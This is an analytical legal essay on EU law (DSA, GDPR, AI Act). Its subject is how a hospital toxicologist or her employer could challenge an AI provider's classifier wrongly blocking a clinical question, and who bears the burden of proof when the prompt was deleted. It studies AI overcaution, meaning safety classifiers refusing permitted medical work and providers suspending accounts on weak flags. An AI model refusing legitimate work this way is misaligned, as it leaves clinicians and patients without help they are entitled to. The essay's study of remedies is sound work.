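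### The statement of reasons

Article 17 requires hosting services to explain four kinds of restriction: limiting the visibility of content, limiting payments, suspending or ending the service "in whole or in part", and suspending or closing an account. The duty applies only if the host acted because the user's content was illegal or broke the host's terms.

Closing the hospital's account would fit the list of restrictions users can challenge, but it is less clear whether a single safety block does. Nobody else was going to see the toxicologist's prompt, so blocking it did not limit its visibility. She would have to argue that the provider suspended part of the service. Husovec counts slowing a service down as this kind of restriction, and switching a user to a weaker model has a similar effect. The provider would reply that it refused one request without suspending any part of the service.

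If Anthropic blocks a harmless request only because of its safety margin, it could argue that it owes no statement of reasons because it was not responding to content that broke its terms. A user with an obviously harmless request might then have a weaker right to an explanation than someone whose request broke the rules.

Where Article 17 applies, a reason code alone does not satisfy it. The table compares the information it requires with what the toxicologist could learn from the label `bio`.

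| Required content | What the label supplies |
| --- | --- |
| The restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts | The refusal, but not how long the flag counts |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Nothing |
| Any use of automated means | Nothing explicit |
| The term that the content broke, and why | A broad policy area |
| How to seek redress | Nothing |

The statement must be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", which gives a provider room to withhold details that would help attackers. But it must also tell users enough to use their remedies effectively. A statement that names the toxicology rule and explains why the clinical exemption failed could meet both requirements.

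The host must send the statement by the day the restriction starts, but only if it knows the user's electronic contact details. An AI provider that identifies the toxicologist by a scrambled code has no address for her, so it could write only to the hospital.

### Complaints to the provider

Article 20 applies only to online platforms, and small companies are generally exempt. For at least six months after telling a user about a decision, the platform must let the user complain electronically and free of charge. It must reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint contains sufficient grounds. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions solely by automated means. A second AI model could help review complaints but could not replace the staff.

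The article does not explicitly require staff to read the disputed content. A provider might therefore claim that an employee who saw only a category and a severity level had supervised the decision. That reading would make the safeguard almost worthless, even if the employee was well qualified.

The staff need the text of the doctor's question to decide whether the classifier misclassified it, and the hospital may have the only copy. Article 20 helps somewhat because it requires platforms to let users submit "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated complaints". For a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), that should mean a secure way to send the prompt with its signed receipt. A form that accepts only a short redacted description would not be enough.

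If the hospital decides not to share the prompt, the staff should say that they could not check what the doctor asked, not that the classifier was right. The outcome of the appeal then depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the DSA's complaint rules do not specify.

### Outside dispute bodies

A platform's users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Article 21 lets the user choose the body and makes the procedure free or nearly free. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user does not have to cover the platform's costs unless the body finds that the user manifestly acted in bad faith.

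The body cannot impose its decision on either side, although both must engage with it in good faith. The user can go to court at any stage. A decision may take 90 days, or 180 in a highly complex case, far longer than OpenAI's usual seven days. A hospital might therefore lose its assistant months before it wins its dispute.

Users could also struggle to find a suitable body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed nine in April 2026. Most specialise in particular social networks, online marketplaces or types of illegal content, and none mentions chatbots. A Hungarian body accepts all types of disputes, but only in Hungarian. Platform Control, a German body, planned to cover all very large online platforms from May 2026, but ChatGPT is not in that category.

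### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it finds information, including on the web, and combines it into an answer. Before the decision, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quoted a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

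OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* adds that breaches can bring fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

These duties could lead to better classifiers. The risks OpenAI must assess include harm to fundamental rights, so an auditor might ask how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses medical questions. But an audit would not remove a flag from a particular account. OpenAI must also publish a summary of its terms that includes the remedies available to users, though this does not oblige it to create new ones. Articles 20 and 21 do not cover ChatGPT, because they apply to online platforms and the Commission designated it as a search engine.

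It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) writes that a request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

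If a doctor asked ChatGPT about a dangerous combination of medicines, the DSA might apply if ChatGPT searched the web but not if it answered from its training. The user doesn't always choose whether ChatGPT searches, so the doctor might not know which rules applied. A classifier could also block the question before any search began.

### Whether ChatGPT is a host

A user's right to a statement of reasons depends on whether ChatGPT stores information at the user's request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that it does, because users write the prompts, return to old conversations and expect ChatGPT to remember what they said earlier. In their view, a user who sends a prompt implicitly asks OpenAI to store it.

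Lorente and Gardhouse's argument is even stronger for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files. The creator deliberately uploads the material and can list the result publicly. They conclude that public custom GPTs meet the definition of an online platform, but that private prompts do not, because OpenAI does not make them available to the public. On this view, someone whose public GPT OpenAI removed could demand reasons, complain and go to a dispute body, while someone with a blocked private prompt could at most demand reasons.

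Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's search function counts as hosting because it stores feedback to personalise its results. This is less convincing than the argument based on saved conversations, because a company may collect feedback for its own purposes, whereas users can reopen a saved conversation.

Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that search engines in general are hosts, because they keep queries to personalise results. They point out that legislators rejected a separate category for search engines, which suggests that search engines belong in an existing one. Scholars have not agreed on this. Even if the argument succeeds, a search engine would have to give users reasons for a block but would not have to provide a complaint system.

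The main argument against calling ChatGPT a host is that the model writes the answers. Lorente and Gardhouse cite Hacker and colleagues, who argue that users request this text but do not provide it. Hacker and colleagues also rely on an EU court ruling that a host can lose its status if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting users' content. A company whose model writes the content is less neutral than one that promotes what users wrote. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini also questions whether a service that generates content can count as a neutral intermediary.

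These objections are much stronger for answers than for prompts, because the user provides the prompts. They also concern a host's protection from liability for other people's content. Husovec treats this protection as separate from the procedural duties, so a host that has lost that protection must still give reasons.

Stan worries that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI this protection, known as safe harbour, and implied that the model's output comes from third parties. But the DSA protects a host from liability only for information it stores at a user's request, so OpenAI could host a user's prompts and files and still be liable for what its model writes.

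ChatGPT probably counts as a host of saved conversations and uploaded files, but no court has decided this yet. Even if a court agreed, it would remain unclear whether refusing one prompt counts as suspending part of the service.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI promises less than Article 17 requires of a host. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), it "may" send users details and reasons after it acts against them. Users can appeal by email or through support, after which OpenAI "may reassess" the decision. The measures it lists include closing accounts, restricting custom GPTs and blocking search results, but it does not list refusing a prompt.

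OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 included ChatGPT accounts it had closed because of content that broke the law or its policies. Reporting these closures does not mean OpenAI accepts that it owes those users an appeal.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its first, covers May to December 2025. The overview says that "some aspects" of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, fall under the Act, but does not list them. It includes prompt classifiers among the protections for the parts outside the Act. For the parts the Act covers, it mentions account actions and web addresses blocked by Anthropic's search supplier, which suggests that the company considers web search covered.

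Under that interpretation, a Claude.ai user whose biology question triggered a classifier would probably have no rights under the DSA, but might have some if Anthropic closed the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says its DSA reports also cover complaint handling, but only for the features within scope. A regulator or court could draw the line elsewhere, but users can't easily dispute Anthropic's choice without the list.

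The report concerns only Claude.ai, so it does not help a hospital that reaches Claude through the API.

### A service that stores nothing

If hosting means storing a user's information, a zero-data-retention (ZDR) provider may not be a host, because it deletes everything after responding. It holds the text in memory while the model works, but the DSA treats brief automatic storage as part of a conduit or caching service if its only purpose is to pass the information on. An AI model produces an answer from the text, so its provider fits neither category well. A ZDR service might therefore not be an intermediary, and the DSA would then not apply to it.

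A doctor with a saved ChatGPT conversation would then arguably have a right to be told the reasons for a block, but a doctor whose hospital had chosen zero data retention (ZDR) would not.

Storing prompts does not necessarily fix this, because a host stores information at the user's request. When Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days to detect misuse, it does so for its own purposes, sometimes against the customer's wishes. The table shows how the definition might apply to different arrangements, though no court has confirmed these answers.

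| Where the text is after the block | Does the AI provider store it at the user's request? | Does the provider owe a statement of reasons? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a saved chat history | Arguably yes | Arguably, if the action is on the Article 17 list |
| In the provider's file storage, after an upload | Yes | Probably, for listed actions based on the file |
| With the provider, under a 30-day safety rule | Probably not | Doubtful |
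| With the provider, in a flagged session kept for up to two years | Probably not | Doubtful |
| In the customer's own cloud account | No; the cloud company stores it | Probably not |
| Nowhere outside the customer's logs, under ZDR | No | Probably not |

The hospital could argue that the provider is still a host because it stores account details and settings. But almost any website with a login does that, and a court might hesitate to treat them all as hosts.

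The definition suits websites, where the host can look at a post again after removing it. But it is a poor way to decide who deserves an explanation from an AI provider, because a customer needs reasons most when the provider has kept no text. The provider could still give reasons without keeping the prompt. Its software could write the statement while the classifier still had the prompt in memory, send it to the hospital, and then delete both. Legislators could fix the definition's shortcoming by requiring reasons from any company that suspends a customer over content, whether or not it stored the content.

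### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Whether or not a service hosts content, Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

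One blocked question will rarely affect someone enough to qualify, but a self-employed researcher who loses an account needed for work might. The right belongs only to individuals, so the hospital could not use it to save its account.

The toxicologist's position is more complicated, because the provider rates her request but the hospital may decide what happens to her. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar division of roles in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay, and lenders used the scores. It argued that it only produced the scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

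The court ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the borrower's protection, because the lender would not know how the agency had reached the score and the agency would owe no explanation under these rules.

Suppose a manager bars the toxicologist from the assistant because an alert rates her request as high severity. She could argue that the manager drew strongly on the rating, which would make the rating itself an automated decision by the provider. She would have to show that the rating concerned her as an identifiable person, that losing the assistant significantly affected her, and that the provider was a controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The hospital is usually the controller for its staff's prompts,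 but a provider enforcing its own usage policy may be one too.

Her claim would be weaker if a clinician had read the log and made an independent judgement before the hospital barred her, but she would then already have had the human review she was asking for.

### Showing secrets to a court

A provider may refuse to explain a classifier's decision because the details would help attackers or reveal a trade secret. The court dealt with a similar refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had denied a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know how the agency had reached its result.

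The court ruled that people affected by such decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. The toxicologist, for example, could learn that the classifier would have passed her question without the attached chart.

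If the company believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets or another person's data, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

This procedure would suit disputes over safety blocks. A provider could show a judge its detailed biology rules and the classifier's score without giving them to a possible attacker. Under ZDR, the hospital would have to supply the prompt, and the judge could protect the patient's details in the same way.

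The ruling interprets an individual's right of access to information about automated decisions that fall under Article 22. It does not create a general procedure for appealing against AI providers, and the hospital could not invoke it on its own behalf.

### Proposed changes and the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a provider to justify automated suspensions. Users would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

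The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on it, and they can change the wording. Anyone relying on Article 22 should therefore check the version in force on the date of the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives some people a right to an explanation, but it will rarely cover a safety block. It applies to significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The law lists these systems by use, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing, and the list does not include deciding whether a chatbot may answer a biology question.

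The toxicologist's case might come closer to the law's list of high-risk uses if her employer used the alerts to judge her, because the list includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A provider's misuse detector has a different purpose, but a hospital that repurposed it to assess staff could bring it under the high-risk rules. The toxicologist would then ask the hospital, not the provider, to explain what part the system played in the hospital's decision.

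### The toxicologist's rights

EU law gives the toxicologist few ways to challenge the first block. The provider deletes her prompt, so it is probably not a host, and it may not know how to contact her. It does not publish her question, so it is not an online platform for this purpose and does not have to offer her a complaint system or access to a dispute body. Article 22 is also unlikely to help, because she can telephone the poisons centre.

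If the hospital bars her, she has more legal options. She can ask it for the personal data it holds about her, including her part of the log, though it may have to remove the patient's details. If the hospital relied heavily on the provider's rating, she can cite *SCHUFA* to argue for human review and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to argue for an explanation.

Her position would also be better if OpenAI had closed a personal ChatGPT account where she had saved conversations. She could then argue that OpenAI was a host and owed her reasons under Article 17. If she depended on the account for her work, she might also have a claim under Article 22.

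### The hospital's rights

The GDPR protects only individuals, so it does not protect the hospital. The hospital can be a recipient under the DSA, but the ZDR agreement that protects its patients probably takes the provider outside the hosting rules. The hospital would have a better claim if the provider suspended it because of a file the provider stored. Even then, it could demand only the reasons for the suspension, unless the provider had also made the file public at the hospital's request.

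The contract matters more for the hospital than either law. Before signing, the hospital should ask for a written explanation of every warning, a review by qualified staff, a secure way to send them a prompt, and a decision before any suspension begins. It could also ask for an independent reviewer whose decision binds the provider, which would go further than Article 21.

Article 23 of the DSA would also be a useful model for the hospital's contract. Before a platform suspends someone for repeatedly posting manifestly illegal content, it must consider how many offending items the person posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. Under a similar test, the provider would have to weigh a few flagged questions about poisoned patients against thousands of ordinary requests before cutting off every ward.

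## Who must prove what when the prompt is missing

Suppose the hospital's contract guarantees an independent review, but the reviewer isn't given the toxicologist's prompt. The hospital says she was treating a patient, and the provider has only a category and a severity level. The reviewer cannot tell which side is right but still has to decide, so the result depends on which side has to prove its case.

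### Two burdens and a standard

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties, and the standard of proof determines how heavy they are:

- The burden of producing evidence falls on the side that must put something forward before the reviewer will consider its case. If the provider has to give a reason for the block and gives none, it loses even if the hospital stays silent.
- The burden of persuasion falls on the side that loses if the reviewer has seen all the evidence and still cannot decide.
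- The standard of proof is how sure the reviewer has to be. English civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not. German judges must be convinced, though some theoretical doubt may remain.

Different sides can carry the two burdens. A reviewer might require the provider to produce its rule and the classifier's verdict, then require the hospital to show that the verdict was wrong. A contract that only puts "the burden of proof" on the provider leaves unclear whether the provider carries one burden or both.

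### What the Digital Services Act settles

Article 17 of the DSA requires a host to state the facts and the rule it relied on for its decision before the user has complained. The DSA probably doesn't apply to most customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

Article 20 requires a platform to reverse its decision if the complaint contains "sufficient grounds" to consider that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's terms. Information "indicating" that the user's conduct did not warrant the measure is also enough. These words suggest that a user can win with less than full proof. But the platform itself judges whether the grounds are sufficient, and the Act does not specify who loses if nobody can check them.

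*Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from ODS Network, the association of certified dispute bodies, argues that a platform must justify any refusal to engage by citing facts about the particular dispute. If it does not, the dispute body will go ahead, and the lack of cooperation "may be to the detriment of the platform". The network applies the same principle to side issues, so a platform that claims a user lives outside the EU, for example, should have to show why it thinks so. These views are not law, but the network has asked regulators to confirm them.

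### What German and Dutch courts have required

In German civil cases, each side generally has to prove the facts that support the rule it relies on. A suspended user therefore has to prove that a contract exists, which is easy, while a platform that closed the account because of a violation normally has to prove that the violation occurred.

In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down terms that Facebook had used to delete posts and suspend accounts over hate speech. It held that Facebook had to tell users about a planned suspension, give its reasons, let them reply, and then reconsider its decision. The court had the text of the disputed posts, so it did not have to consider what happens when the text is missing.

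German courts also expect a party to supply details that only it knows, even if the other side has the burden of persuasion. The provider might therefore have to explain its rule and the classifier's verdict, and the hospital might have to discuss what its doctor typed instead of simply denying a violation. But the courts demand only what a party can reasonably disclose, and the patient's confidentiality would limit what the hospital could disclose.

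Under another German rule, if someone destroys a document to stop an opponent from using it, the court may accept the opponent's account of what it contained. A provider that deletes every prompt on schedule does not do so for that purpose. Courts can also penalise careless destruction, but it would be hard to call the deletion careless when the hospital's own contract required it.

Dutch law starts from a similar rule and lets judges depart from it when fairness requires it. In medical negligence cases, Dutch courts usually leave the burden of proof with the patient but make the doctor supply the facts the patient needs to argue the case. A court could treat an AI provider like the doctor, since the provider knows how its classifier works and the customer does not.

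In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud were entitled to an explanation under the GDPR. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was more than symbolic. The court did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had breached the DSA by restricting a user's account without giving him adequate reasons.

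In these cases the company had to justify its decision or explain how it reached it. None involved a company that had deleted the evidence to keep a promise to the complaining customer.

### How Appeals Centre Europe decides without the content

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, regularly has to decide cases without the evidence. It reviews decisions by social media platforms, not AI providers. Jahangir (2025), in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, reports that it started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. A dispute goes through these steps:

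1. The user fills in a form, explains the complaint in up to 3,500 characters and confirms that the information is true.
2. The Centre checks that the dispute falls within its scope.
3. It asks the platform for the disputed content. For a suspended account, it asks for the last item that supposedly broke the rules.
4. If the content arrives, a reviewer compares it with the platform's own rules and upholds or overturns the decision.
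5. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default. When a user complains that harmful content is still online, the reviewer can open the user's link instead.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* define a default decision as one where the platform did not give the Centre enough information to tell whether the platform was right. The user wins, but the Centre has not found that the platform made a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe's *FAQs* now use the term "procedural decision", and also describe one that favours the platform. The Centre issues this kind if it accepts a case and then verifies information from the platform showing that the case falls outside the law's scope.

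The user has to produce little evidence, and the platform has to produce more. In a default case, the Centre never decides whether either side has met the burden of persuasion.

Appeals Centre Europe's caseload has grown quickly. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) records 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. The Centre initially accepted more than 19,600 of them as eligible, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Its reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions and overturned the platform in 74 per cent of them.

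Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 7,378 default decisions for an overlapping period, April 2025 to March 2026. These made up 72 per cent of the Centre's decisions. In the cases where it saw the content, the Centre overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, so platforms lost 59 per cent of them. Counting the defaults as mistakes would raise that figure to 88 per cent.

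| Type of dispute, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decided by default | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned after seeing the content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspended accounts | The vast majority | Fewer than 150 | 35 per cent |
| Removed content | About two-thirds | Nearly 600 | 52 per cent |
| Content left online | About a third | More than 2,100 | 63 per cent |

Defaults were least common when the content was still online, probably in part because the reviewer could open a link. A blocked prompt has no public link, so appealing the block is more like disputing an account suspension.

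Defaults used to be less common. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) counted more than 1,500 decisions by August 2025, over three-quarters of them against the platform. Courthouse News reported that nearly two-thirds of the users' wins were defaults, which works out to about half of all decisions. The increase since then is probably due to disputes over account suspensions, which the Centre began accepting in June 2025.

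A default win may not restore the account, because the platform doesn't have to follow the Centre's decisions. The Centre hears every week from frustrated users who won but still don't know whether the suspension was justified.

### Why platforms do not send the content

Thomas Hughes, who runs the Centre, told Jahangir that platforms either cannot find the content or refuse to share it. He blames failed searches on the platforms' own tools, because the platforms agreed in advance what information users would have to supply. Some platforms have sent only the short biography from a suspended user's profile, which is of little use to a reviewer. According to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*, platforms often cite "operational limitations".

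Platforms that refuse often argue that they suspended the user for behaviour, not content, which would put the dispute outside the DSA. ODS Network accepts this argument when someone logs in from a blocked device or runs many accounts to inflate their popularity. It rejects the argument when a platform suspends someone for repeatedly posting forbidden content, and wants reviewers to see every post that counted against the user. An AI provider could likewise claim that it suspended the hospital for a pattern of use rather than for any particular prompt.

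Privacy is another common explanation. In 2025 the Centre received no content from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it, according to Black Belt News Network. YouTube replied that the Centre lacked the safeguards YouTube needed to share users' data. Hughes called this misleading, since Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had signed data-sharing agreements with the Centre. YouTube later signed one too and sent its first items. But the Centre asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 pieces of content between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two.

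Some platforms also argue that the GDPR obliges them to delete account data after six months. ODS Network points out that these platforms keep records of violations for much longer when they want to count them towards a suspension. It proposes that platforms keep the evidence behind a permanent suspension for at least 360 days. An AI provider that has promised zero data retention (ZDR) could not keep the prompts covered by it without breaking that promise.

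### When the provider kept a privacy promise

A ZDR provider deletes harmless and dangerous prompts alike, so a reviewer can infer nothing about the toxicologist's question from its absence. Ruling against someone who withholds evidence is often fair because people tend to withhold what would hurt them, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a provider that deletes every prompt.

Default decisions also put pressure on platforms to cooperate. Meta can respond by improving its search tools, but a ZDR provider could respond only by keeping prompts. A strict default rule might therefore end the privacy arrangement that the hospital wanted.

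Still, the provider is responsible for more than the deletion. It chose to offer ZDR and to suspend customers over flags it cannot check afterwards. It could also have issued a signed receipt that would let a reviewer verify the hospital's copy of the prompt. Keeping its promise to delete the prompt is a good excuse for not producing it, but not for failing to produce the rule, the classifier version or the reasons.

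The hospital also differs from a suspended Instagram user, who may have lost the posts along with the account, because it may have a complete log. If it could safely show the log to an independent reviewer but refuses, ruling in its favour by default would reward it for withholding evidence.

It would be fairer to count each missing item against the side that could reasonably have supplied it. A missing blocking rule would count against the provider, and a prompt that the hospital kept but won't show to anyone would count against the hospital. If neither side could have supplied an item, such as a prompt the hospital never logged, the reviewer should not rule against either side by default and has to rely on the burden of persuasion instead.

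### How much a flag proves

Before choosing who should carry that burden, it helps to know how much the classifier's flag proves. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged request is harmful is therefore

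95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 per cent

A flagged request is about 94 times as likely to be harmful as the average request, but more than 99 in 100 flagged requests are still harmless. If the provider had to show that a request was more likely than not harmful, it would lose every appeal in which the flag was its only evidence. For half of flagged requests to be harmful at the same detection rate, the provider would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

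These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If one request in 100 were harmful, the probability would be about 49 per cent. A reviewer would need the provider's real figures.

### When a small probability is enough

A provider can reasonably block a request that is probably harmless if answering a harmful one would be bad enough. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, C the cost of a wrong block and H the cost of a wrong release. Keeping the block costs (1 − p)C on average, and lifting it costs pH. Keeping it is better when

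pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. The flagged request, at 0.94 per cent, is below that, so the reviewer should lift the block. If a wrong release is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent and the block should stay. The answer changes when a wrong release is about 105 times as bad as a wrong block.

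The threshold works as a standard of proof. The usual civil standard, more likely than not, corresponds to cases where the two mistakes are equally harmful.

H and C are both hard to estimate. H is the average harm from answering one harmful request, which is far smaller than the damage from a biological attack, because most people who ask would fail or could find the answer elsewhere. C, the harm from wrongly blocking someone, depends on who is asking. If H is 1,000 times C for a student, and C is 20 times as large for a doctor with a dying patient, then H is only 50 times C for the doctor, and the provider should lift the block for the doctor but keep it for the student.

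### Repeated flags and account bans

Three flags on the same question would be much stronger evidence than one if they were independent. Each would multiply the odds that the question was harmful by 95, and together they would raise the probability to about 99 per cent.

The toxicologist's flags are not independent, because the classifier probably misclassified her reworded question for the same reason as the original. Suppose that after one mistaken flag, the classifier flags 80 per cent of harmless rewordings and 98 per cent of harmful ones. Each further flag multiplies the odds that her request is harmful by only 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. After three flags, the probability that it is harmful is about 1.4 per cent, barely higher than after the first.

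Flags on her colleagues' questions also add little, because her colleagues treat poisonings too and ask about lethal doses. If the classifier flags 30 per cent of harmless questions from such a ward, a single flag leaves the probability that the question is harmful at about 0.03 per cent. That is too low to justify the block, even if a wrong release is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block. The provider should therefore compare the hospital's flags with those of similar hospitals, not with those of its average customer. It would first have to verify that the customer is a hospital, or anyone could claim the same allowance.

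A ban also needs stronger evidence than a block because a mistaken ban does more harm. Suppose cutting off the whole hospital does 500 times as much harm as one wrong block, and H is still 1,000 times the harm of that block. The threshold becomes 500 ÷ 1,500, or 33 per cent, and three related flags, at 1.4 per cent, are far below it.

A dangerous user who keeps the account can try again, so the provider could argue that H is higher too. But the classifier would still check every request, so the ban's extra benefit comes mainly from stopping the one in 20 harmful requests that the classifier misses in this example. Blocking a single user would bring much of the same benefit with far less downside.

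### Four rules for the toxicologist's case

If the hospital shows the reviewer a genuine prompt that the clinical exemption covers, it should win whoever has the burden of proof. The choice of rule matters when the prompt is missing, and the table compares four rules for that case. Under the last rule, the user must prove that a single block in a highly dangerous category was wrong, while the provider must justify a suspension.

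| Rule | Hospital has records of the poisoning but no prompt | Hospital offers only a description | Hospital does not reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider proves the violation | Hospital wins | Hospital wins | Hospital wins |
| The user proves the mistake | Hospital probably loses | Hospital loses | Hospital loses |
| The burden shifts after a credible account | Hospital wins unless the provider has more than the flags | Hospital loses | Hospital loses |
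| The burden varies with severity | No suspension; the flags probably stay | No suspension; the flags stay | No suspension; the flags stay |

### If the provider has to prove the violation

This rule follows the German approach, in which the company that imposes a penalty must justify it. The hospital would win without disclosing anything about its patient, because a few related flags fall far short of proof.

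A poisoner with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract would win an appeal in the same way, by saying nothing. The provider could never suspend a customer whose prompts it had promised to delete, no matter how many of them it flagged.

The damage would be limited, because winning an appeal clears the account without switching off the classifier. Providers can also check who a customer is before they approve ZDR and give up the evidence. This is a good answer for an established hospital, but a much weaker one for a new company with few records or when an attacker has stolen an approved customer's password.

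### If the user has to prove the mistake

There is a practical case for making the hospital prove that the block was wrong, because the hospital can keep a log and the provider has promised not to. This would also prevent a dishonest customer from winning an appeal by staying silent.

But an honest hospital might have to disclose a patient's records to keep its account, and a hospital that kept no logs would lose its appeal however absurd the flag was. The provider would also have less reason to reduce false alarms, since customers would suffer the consequences of most of them.

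Defenders of the rule could reply that an independent reviewer can read the log in confidence, and that a receipt can show the log is genuine. That would answer much of the privacy objection for a large hospital that knew about the rule when it set up its software. But a small clinic may have no usable log and nobody to prepare the appeal. A provider should not be able to close the clinic's account based on flags that are usually wrong.

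### If a credible account shifts the burden

EU law on discrimination at work uses a rule of this kind. An employee must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none.

The hospital could produce the patient's admission record, the poisons centre's note of the toxicologist's call, and a statement from a senior doctor. To keep the block, the provider would then need more evidence than the flags, such as signs that someone had stolen the toxicologist's password. The hospital would not have to prove its innocence. Even if a wrong release is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, evidence about ten times as likely to come from an honest user as from a dangerous one would bring the probability that a user with a single flag is dangerous below the threshold for blocking.

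Dishonest appellants are the main difficulty, because an AI model can write a convincing story about a poisoned patient in seconds.

The reviewer should therefore shift the burden of proof to the provider only when the user offers evidence that someone outside the dispute can confirm, and a well-written description is not enough. An admission record is harder to fake than a description, and a hospital that submitted a forged one would risk its contract and its reputation. The provider could also refuse further appeals from anyone it caught lying.

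Experience with social media appeals is mildly reassuring. ODS Network reported in May 2026 that disputes so far showed no worrying pattern of abuse, and Appeals Centre Europe can reject repetitive or abusive ones. But the network's members earn fees from disputes, including those they decide by default. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) criticises this arrangement because users currently pay nothing and the platform pays regardless of who wins, which rewards quantity over quality. Someone who wants help with a weapon also has more reason to lie than someone who wants a removed photograph put back online.

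The Centre's rules used to set a fee of five euros, which it refunded to users who won. A similar deposit might discourage careless appeals to an AI provider, though it would hardly stop a determined attacker.

### If the burden varies with severity

This rule comes closest to the cost calculation if severity includes the harm done by the penalty as well as the danger of the request. On weak evidence, a flag for help with a biological weapon could justify blocking one answer but not closing a hospital's account.

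A provider could abuse the rule by rating every request as highly dangerous. Honest specialists such as toxicologists and virologists would also face the hardest appeals, because they work in the most restricted areas every day.

The provider could answer the first complaint by setting its categories in advance and letting an outside auditor check how it applies them. To help the specialists, it could combine this rule with the shifting burden. The toxicologist would still have to present evidence first when contesting an individual flag, but the admission record and the poisons centre's note would be enough to make the provider justify the flag.

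That combination is probably the fairest of these options for a provider that has kept its privacy promise. The provider would first give the rule, the reason and the classifier version. The hospital would reply with the prompt or with outside evidence, and the provider would have to justify any suspension with more than a count of related flags. If the hospital had no log or other records, the flags would stay until they expired, but the provider could not use them alone to cut off every ward.

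## What past appeals show about wrong decisions

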